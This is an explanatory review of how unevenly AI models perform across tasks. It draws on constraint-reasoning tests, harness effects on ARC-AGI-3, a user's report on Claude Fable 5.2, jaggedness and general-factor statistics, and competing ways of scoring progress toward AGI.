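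The curves for the car wash and the coffee shop had much the same shape in every model. The need for the car mostly lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. At 100 metres, six of the seven models still favoured walking. They switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, apparently because the car wash was too far to walk to.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, but its score also changed with distance. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with, at 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away. The car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, enough to put them below zero.

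Li and colleagues also replaced either the distance or the goal with different wording. When the new wording contradicted the original, changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal. When the new wording was neutral, it had 1.2 to 19 times as much effect. The researchers treat these figures as a sign that distance matters more, not as a precise measure of how much more.

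#### When "drive" is the wrong answer

A model can also answer "drive" without taking account of the car. If it always recommends driving, it will pass the usual test but give bad advice to someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a few words. Replacing a couch with a lamp, for example, removes the problem of carrying something heavy and reverses the right answer. They define selectivity as

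*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

where *p*_A is how often a model makes the choice the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and *p*_R is how often it makes the same choice when the constraint is absent. A model that always recommends driving has a selectivity of zero.

| Model | Constraint applies (*p*_A) | Constraint absent (*p*_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
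| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the questions on which these same people largely agreed. But the better models clearly detect most constraints, and their more common mistake is applying one that isn't there.

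The original weakness partly remains. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models tested made the right choice 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they correctly chose driving on average only 46% of the time. On an earlier set of questions from the same group, DeepSeek-R1 answered 57.8% of this kind correctly, even though its developer had trained it heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This suggests that such training doesn't fully transfer to everyday errands.

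These results date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they don't cover the newest models. A correct answer to the original question would also be weak evidence of capability, because the question spread so widely that it is probably in the training data by now.

Models seem less easily misled by irrelevant details than they used to be. The Yale Review describes a 2025 study by Apple researchers in which a word problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, but all the models tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. The newer test added an irrelevant clause, such as the colour of the couch's cover, to questions in which the constraint applied. This changed the share of right choices by at most 2.3 percentage points. Arithmetic problems and everyday choices are very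 different, so comparing the two tests isn't a clean measure of progress.

#### The same question in different prompts

The text around a question can matter as much as the model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with instructions to reason using STAR (situation, task, action, result), a job-interview technique. In all 100 trials of a follow-up run, the model said to drive and mentioned that the car had to be there. With the same instructions inside a commercial product's longer prompt, it said to drive in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another.

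The model's parameters didn't change, so they already contained the knowledge it needed. This may also help explain why Karpathy got a wrong answer from Claude Opus 4.7 when its predecessor had a perfect score on constraints that applied. The predecessor had to choose between two labelled options, with no other instructions that could interfere.

However, a prompt that corrects a model's answer to one question may not improve its judgment in general. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that asked the model to list the conditions the goal depends on. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.041. When a fourth prompt asked models to imagine that an important object or place was unavailable, DeepSeek-R1 applied absent constraints 31 percentage points more often and did no better when the constraints were real.

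### One model in two harnesses

Among well-known tests, ARC-AGI-3 shows the largest effect of a harness. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a series of actions. People can solve all the games. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model has to decide what to carry forward in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work.

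| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better at the lowest setting with OpenAI's memory features than at the highest setting without them. Both results came from the same model, so a difference in training data can't explain the gap. Much of its apparent weakness in the Standard harness came from losing track of its own work. OpenAI may have trained Astra to use these features, though, so the gain could depend on post-training as well as on the software.

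ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Standard score is better for comparing models, because each model gets the same interface. The other score is a better guide to what Astra can do in a product with the same memory features.

Astra also learned the games efficiently, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter. The comparison group came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. This is good evidence that a model can cope with unfamiliar rules, and it counts against the idea that models can only repeat what they have practised. But some of the games are public, and all of them can be restarted and scored automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore train a model on similar games, and only OpenAI knows how much relevant practice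 Astra had.

#### Turning the screen into symbols

Astra's notes suggest why it did so well despite its poor results on other visual tests. It described each game in a compact notation of its own, much like computer code. One entry gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it was facing. Others listed the position of each control and the order in which to lengthen or shorten parts of a mechanism. Planning a move from this notation is more like programming than interpreting an image.

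In a more advanced harness, where it could also run code, Astra wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for fighting and predicting the patrols. Another checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The people in the comparison group had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

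The notation could work as a remedy for weak vision, though ARC Prize doesn't present it as one. The notes refer to colours by number and positions by exact coordinates, and both are easy to read from a simple game screen. A realistic picture doesn't come with these symbols, so a program has to extract them first. GPT-5.5's attempt with the beads and strands failed at that step.

Symbols and tools therefore help most when software can convert a picture into symbols accurately. They let a model use its strength in code to make up for weak vision, which can raise its score without improving its vision. Developers could extend this method by improving the conversion.

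### What one user still finds missing

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship and a co-author of the consultant study, described his early access to Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, posted on One Useful Thing on 9 November 2026. The post is one person's report on a few demanding projects. He finds that the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. In April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he had described models as too unreliable to use without human expertise.

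Fable did very well on the technical work. Mollick asked it to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first attempt.

Fable had more trouble with a website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick asked for something fun, but the first version was an accurate, joyless 15-week course with tests, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but found none of them itself, although it had used other agents to check the wording and the facts.

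A research project went wrong in a similar way. Fable chose a question about the cost of registering a company, found the data and wrote a paper whose design Mollick considers clever. He had asked it to have other agents criticise the work. It responded to every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages. He had also asked it to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the methods before looking at the results. Fable never made its plans public, and it wrote some of them after it had earlier results.

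Most of these faults fit Karpathy's account. A program can test whether a game runs, but has no simple way to test whether a course is dull or a paper too long. The text account explains them less well, since the web has plenty of book reviews and advice on cutting drafts. The failure to preregister doesn't fit Karpathy's account, because software could easily have checked for a public record.

Mollick did not give the same vague requests to people, and some of them might also have produced a dull course. He is unsure whether the problems with the Auden site came from a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to explain what he wanted. To find out, researchers could give the same brief to several models and professional designers, and have judges rate the first drafts without knowing who or what made them.

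## Measuring unevenness and whether abilities rise together

A model's percentage score on a test means little without people's scores to compare it with. Researchers have to put scores from different tests on a common scale before they can measure how uneven a model's abilities are or whether newer models are less uneven than older ones.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues use people's results to set the scale. They take a model's score *x*ᵢ on test *i*, subtract the human average μᵢ, and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

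*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

A value of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, it does better than about 84% of people. A model can be so far ahead on one test that this test would swamp all the others, so the method limits every value to the range from −*C* to *C*. Morris and colleagues use a cap of *C* = 3 as an example. The jaggedness index is the spread of the resulting values:

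*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

Here *N* is the number of tests and *z̄* is the average of the *z* values. The index is zero if the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same margin on every test.

The worked example compares two Google models on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition scored out of 15, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Human scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points on the AIME and 22.8 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1.

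| | Mathematics | *z* | Visual puzzles | *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tests, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* values. It is about 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). By this measure the newer model is smoother, because it improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics.

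Morris and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration and don't endorse the two tests. A few calculations show how much the index depends on choices unrelated to the model.

One problem is that tests have a maximum score. Full marks would give a *z* of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model with perfect scores on both would have a jaggedness of 0.47, even though it had shown no weakness on either. Gemini 3 Pro was so close to full marks in mathematics that its *z* could rise by only 0.21. Part of its apparent smoothness may come from the mathematics test being too easy to measure further progress.

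The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. The example uses experts for mathematics but a broader group for the puzzles. Most adults would solve very few AIME problems, so a comparison with all adults would almost certainly put both models at the cap of 3 in mathematics. The index would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. With a higher cap, both figures could be much larger.

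The choice of tests can reverse the ranking. Suppose researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten mathematics tests instead of one, and its *z* was 1.99 on all of them. Its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.87, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, without any change in the model. A collection that mostly tests what models do well will make their abilities look even.

Morris and colleagues discuss choosing the tests by broad cognitive abilities, by practical skills, or by the tasks people use AI for. Psychologists' lists of broad abilities have a manageable ten to twenty entries, but success on tests of those abilities may not carry over to real work. Lists of practical skills are easier for users to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000 entries. No choice is neutral, so the full set of *z* values is more informative than the index alone.

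### Good models tend to be good at many things

Other researchers use a method from psychology to study how scores vary between models, without reference to the human average. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in the test scores of 591 language models, most of them small. They had started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies. On 12 tests, including mathematics, history and common sense, the average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

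A simplified formula shows how correlations between tests lead to a dominant factor. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variation that a single weighted sum of the scores can capture is

share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

The first principal component is the weighted sum of standardized test scores that captures the most variance. With 12 tests, it accounts for 8% of the total variance if the tests are unrelated, 54% if every pair correlates at 0.5, and 75% if every pair correlates at 0.73. Factor analysis, the method Ilić and Gignac used, excludes variance specific to each test and usually gives a somewhat lower figure.

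The human correlations also give a baseline for the jaggedness index. If each pair of tests has a correlation of about 0.5, a typical person has an index of about 0.5 on two tests and 0.7 on a dozen. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91 on two tests is therefore less than twice a typical person's index. A target of zero would require a model to be more even than most people.

Several later studies also found that one dimension accounts for most of the variation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models that had only been pretrained. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly an average of all the tests. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, the third mainly programming, and the three together captured about 97%. Ruan and colleagues used these components to predict accurately,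 from the results of weaker models, how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar result in a public leaderboard from July 2026. For the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 tests, the first component captured 79.4% of the variation. The average correlation was 0.79, for which the formula above gives 81%.

#### What the general factor could be

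A general factor shows that scores rise and fall together, but not why. The cause could be a single underlying ability, or scores could rise together because newer and larger models tend to have more and better training data on nearly every subject. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date from every score lowered that factor's share of the tests' common variation from 74.5% to about 60%. Much of the pattern therefore comes from comparing old models with new ones, although a good deal remains among models of the same age.

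Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes another difference from people, which is that models are not independent of one another as participants in a psychological study are. Developers train them on overlapping internet text and design each one to improve on the last. He also reports that the first component's share of the variation in scores on four tests fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. That would be an important change, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. With so few, the first component captures at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. Krakauer rightly calls the finding provisional.

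The choice of tests limits all of these results. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests measured spatial ability, and they say this omission may have inflated the general factor. Zhu left the only test with pictures out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. The *ADELE technical blog* objects more broadly that one study of language models found three factors where another found one. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for AI. The high correlations are good evidence that abilities measured through text rise together, but much weaker evidence that the abilities to see and handle objects rise with them.

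### What Epoch AI's index leaves over

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results, relies on these correlations for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out the formula at its core:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is now the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points higher should score 73%, and a model 20 points higher should score 88%. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so Epoch AI can compare two models that have taken different tests. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

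*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that one number can't describe a model completely but still predicts most scores well. Another analysis of much the same data, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for patterns in what a single number misses. Its first component captured about half of the variation in scores, less than in the studies above, perhaps because the tests were more varied and included video and computer use. The analysis also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

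The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models with a high value did well on tests that required a series of actions on a computer, but badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five highest values belonged to Claude models. The five lowest belonged to OpenAI models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general scores would suggest. They had mostly been worse at mathematics, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

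Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar test scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve them all at once because customers want them all. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become equally good at mathematics.

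Even if abilities depend on separate bodies of training data, scores will rise together as long as developers keep adding data on every subject. A single underlying ability would produce the same correlations. A strong general factor therefore neither supports the coverage explanation nor rules it out.

Epoch AI found that correlations between tests were nearly as high across subjects (a median of 0.68) as within them (0.79). This could mean that learning transfers widely, but it could also reflect the age of the models. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A better check would be whether a new test unlike anything in the training data also correlates with the rest, but outsiders can't be sure what a model's training data contained.

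### Rising together and still behind people

The general-factor studies don't contradict the idea that models are jagged. Even if a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at everything else, its abilities can still be uneven, as the following invented scores show.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Human average | Human standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
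| Mathematics | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 40 | 15 |
| General knowledge | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Clock reading | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 90 | 10 |

From A to D, each model improves on the previous one by a constant amount on every test. The correlation between any two tests is exactly 1, and a single component accounts for all the variation. Yet every model is far worse than people at reading clocks. Even Model D, which scores three standard deviations above the human average in mathematics, scores three below it at reading clocks.

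A correlation between test scores depends only on how the models compare with one another. Subtracting ten points from every model's clock score would put the models further behind people but leave all the correlations unchanged. A general factor therefore cannot reveal a weakness that all models share. Researchers have to compare the models with people to detect one.

Epoch AI's index has the same limitation. Epoch AI states that the index reflects what is difficult for AI models, not for people, so if every model does badly at clock reading, the software gives the test a high difficulty however easy people find it. Epoch AI also scales its separate indices for mathematics and software engineering to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so comparing them can't show whether models as a group have improved faster in one subject.

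Adding people to the single scale would not solve the problem, because under the formula anyone with a higher capability than a model should beat it on every test. An average adult who beats Model D at reading clocks but loses to it in mathematics has no sensible place on the scale. Describing the adult and the model would take at least two numbers each.

The invented scores also show how a cap can mislead. On clock reading, the *z* values are −7.5, −6, −4.5 and −3, but a cap of 3 turns them all into −3:

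| Jaggedness index | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a cap of 3 | 1.41 | 1.78 | 2.16 | 2.55 |
| Without a cap | 3.54 | 3.19 | 2.86 | 2.55 |

With the cap, the models appear to become steadily more jagged, because the index counts their progress in mathematics but not on clocks. Without it, they become steadily smoother. Anyone who reports a trend in jaggedness should therefore check whether it holds with a different cap. Morris and colleagues mention one alternative, using medians to limit the influence of extreme scores.

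### Rating what each task requires

Even a complete set of scores describes only the tests a model has taken, but a user usually wants to know whether the model will succeed at something new. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to predict this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) by rating what each question demands.

They wrote 18 rating guides, each with examples for levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people think, and five cover branches of knowledge. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

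The other two guides cover things that make a question harder or easier without changing the abilities it needs. Volume is the amount of work in a question. Ten simple additions are more likely to produce a mistake than one, though they require no more mathematical skill. Atypicality is how unusual a question is. Zhou and colleagues include it because a model may answer a familiar question correctly by having memorised something similar. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

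The method then has three steps:

1. A language model applies the guides to every question in a large set of existing tests. With 16,108 questions and 18 guides, this produced 289,944 ratings.
2. Researchers give the questions to the model they want to assess and plot its success against the level of each demand. The level at which its performance breaks down gives an estimate of each ability.
3. They rate a new task with the same guides and compare its demands with the model's abilities.

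For example, suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task requires level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. Its average level is well above the task's average demand, so a single overall score would wrongly suggest success.

To make more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the ratings and on records of which questions each model had answered correctly. Across 15 language models and 63 kinds of task, it predicted success on individual questions better than programs that used only the questions' text. Its advantage was largest on kinds of task and whole tests that it had not been trained on, which is stronger evidence for the method than a good fit to past scores.

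The ability profiles also show that model size and written reasoning improve different abilities. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that write out their reasoning were better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other people. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's knowledge of facts depends heavily on the text it was trained on, while written reasoning helps with unfamiliar procedures.

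The atypicality ratings could eventually help test the coverage explanation more directly. If two questions demand the same abilities at the same levels and models do worse on the more unusual one, that is evidence that the cause is a lack of similar training data rather than difficulty. But rating how unusual a question seems is no substitute for counting similar examples in the training data. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, reports that they were produced by GPT-4o. Its ratings may themselves depend on its training data.

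The method was also designed for language models, so these results cover neither pictures nor physical skill. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use a different set of 18 abilities that includes understanding objects and space. They set the levels so that most adults could meet level 1 but only a small minority could meet level 5. They found that six AI systems differed more across abilities than across model families. The invented table has this pattern too, with the same strengths and weaknesses in every model.

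To match the systems to jobs, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees how important each ability was for their work, because few employers have a collection of typical tasks that someone could rate. The answers show which abilities matter most, but not what level a job requires. The resulting scores can therefore identify the most suitable of several systems, but not whether any of them is good enough.

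## What unevenness implies for claims about general intelligence

A capability profile shows where a model is behind people, but not how far behind it can be and still count as generally intelligent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches people across a broad range of abilities. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition, test or threshold.

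Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is some of the best evidence for OpenAI's AGI claim. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the test's organisers cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds that lack the real world's open-ended complexity. Astra also failed three times to count 106 rings in a picture. People who accept both results can still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

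Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied five kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, while those based on levels of capability, human mental tests and how efficiently a system learns did not. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for current models, but the definitions will probably still give conflicting results because they measure different things.

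### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. They took the list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests.

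| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Working out hidden rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, pictures and video |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
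| Vision | 0 | 4 | Half of perception, all visual reasoning and search |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which means that it could not, for example, recall the plot of a story that a user showed it the day before. In vision, it got two of the four points for perception and two of the three for generating pictures, but none for visual reasoning or for searching a complicated scene.

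GPT-5's total score is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Vision and hearing account for ten of these points, and working memory for pictures and sounds adds two more. The version of GPT-4 tested could not process images or sound, so more than a third of the improvement came from abilities that started at zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models are strong where they can draw on vast training data and weak in what they call "foundational cognitive machinery". The coverage explanation fits the high scores for knowledge, reading and mathematics. But they didn't measure coverage, and models are also trained heavily on mathematics through reinforcement learning.

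The definition leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure the mind, not a system's motors or sensors. A few questions concern physical actions, such as which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but a system could score 100% without being able to close one. The line between mind and hardware is also hard to draw. The butter-fetching robot's failures, for instance, came from the models that controlled it, not from its motors. Leaving out physical skill removes one of the largest known gaps from the score.

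The definition describes tasks and has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model and two graders may disagree. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd doubted that GPT-5.4 would reach 100% on all ten abilities, even with a harness to help its memory, but he did not test it. The 57% score is therefore out of date as a measure of the best models, but it is still a good example for working out how a total should treat a missing ability.

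### How much one missing ability should count

A total score lets strengths offset weaknesses. A system with full marks on nine of the ten abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90%, yet it would remember nothing from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

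*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*)

Each *s* is the score on one ability. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, which is 57% for GPT-5. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. GPT-5 scored zero on one ability, so its geometric mean is zero and would be even if the other nine scores were perfect.

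That single zero causes nearly all of the drop. The geometric mean of GPT-5's other nine scores is 58%, not far below their arithmetic mean of 63%. Ordinary unevenness lowers the geometric mean fairly little, but a zero in any area reduces it to zero.

Fourati's compromise is to average *M*ₚ over every value of *p* from −1 to 1, which combines lenient and strict rules in one number. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%. The published scores, which add up to 57%, produce about 23%.)

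This measure has its own weakness, which is that it is very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. Suppose GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 1%, an improvement that no user would notice. The arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 57.1%, but Fourati's measure would rise from 23% to about 36%. In an example of a possible GPT-6, Fourati raises the same score to 30% and leaves the others unchanged. The measure then reaches about 54%, and roughly two fifths of the increase comes from the first percentage point. Graders would therefore need to distinguish 0% from 1% very accurately, and these tests don't allow that.

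The strict means also depend on how Fourati handles zeros. The paper reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 because the calculation replaces each zero with one millionth. Using one trillionth instead would give about 4%. Fourati cites GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, as support for the lower total. This is weak support because the percentage on any test depends on how hard its questions are.

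Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that cannot store anything cannot build on experience, so the two gaps shouldn't lower the score equally. Reynolds would base the weights partly on how strongly each ability is associated with the general factor in people, and partly on which abilities the others depend on. One illustrative set gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory and literacy 12% each, vision and hearing 8% each, storing and retrieving memories 7% each, and speed 6%.

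| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 1% for storing memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 57.1% |
| Reynolds's sample weights | 30% | 64% | 64% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 23% | 36% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | 1% |

These weights raise GPT-5's total because they give more weight to the subjects it is good at and reduce the penalty for having no lasting memory from ten points to seven, even though Reynolds uses that lack of memory to argue against equal weights. Other weights could increase the penalty, but in any weighted sum, a zero on one ability lowers the total by no more than that ability's weight. If an ability is indispensable, it needs a separate minimum score.

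Reynolds makes a better objection to testing a model only once. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% in a new session tomorrow. Reynolds proposes repeating the tests after one day, three days and a week, without the earlier conversation, and gradually removing the model's aids. In an invented example, two systems score 80% at retrieving information with their aids. One falls to 20% without them, because they were substituting for an ability it lacked. The other falls only to 65%, because its aids were extending an ability it already had.

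Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for aids that hide a gap, such as giving a model a very long record of past work because it can't remember any. After days or weeks of work, such a record takes a lot of computation to process and becomes unwieldy. But a gap that a tool fills reliably matters much less to a user than to someone studying the model, so a fair report would give scores with and without the tool.

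### Percentiles instead of a pass mark

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

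An evaluator would first test a system on each faculty, using private tasks so that the system could not have trained on the answers. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions. They don't set any of these profiles as the threshold for AGI.

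If people's scores on ten cognitive faculties follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, roughly the level psychologists find between mental tests, only one person in eleven scores above the median on all ten. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans on any faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, ten people in eleven can't match it either. A more useful standard would be whether a system has any weakness far outside the normal human range, such as counting worse than nearly every adult.

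The framework counts control of a body or robot as part of generation, so it covers more physical skill than the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. It mentions touch and smell but doesn't yet break them down into abilities. It also recommends testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. But as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures searching rather than memory, and the people in the comparison would need the same access.

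So far, the paper's only profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition too weak, and say they are helping to build better ones. Until those exist, researchers can use the framework to compare a current model with the median only on faculties they already test well.

### Whether the gaps have to close first

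Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, thinks developers must overcome unevenness before they can reach AGI. He told a summit in New Delhi in February that today's systems are very good at certain things and very poor at others, and that AGI was still five to eight years away (Observer, 2026). He said these systems also lack longer-term planning and continual learning (the ability to keep learning after release).

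Todd gives a practical reason for such a high standard. An AI with important gaps remains a tool that makes people more productive, because someone has to do the parts it cannot. An AI without such gaps could work independently, which would resemble adding workers to the economy and could change growth far more than earlier technologies did. By this argument, an AI could meet the standard without matching people at everything, as long as its remaining gaps don't force a person to stay involved.

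Ethan Mollick sets a lower standard in his One Useful Thing post on Claude Fable 5.2, asking whether an AI can match most experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs, since using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. Even by this standard, his answer is "almost", and he calls the result "Jagged AGI".

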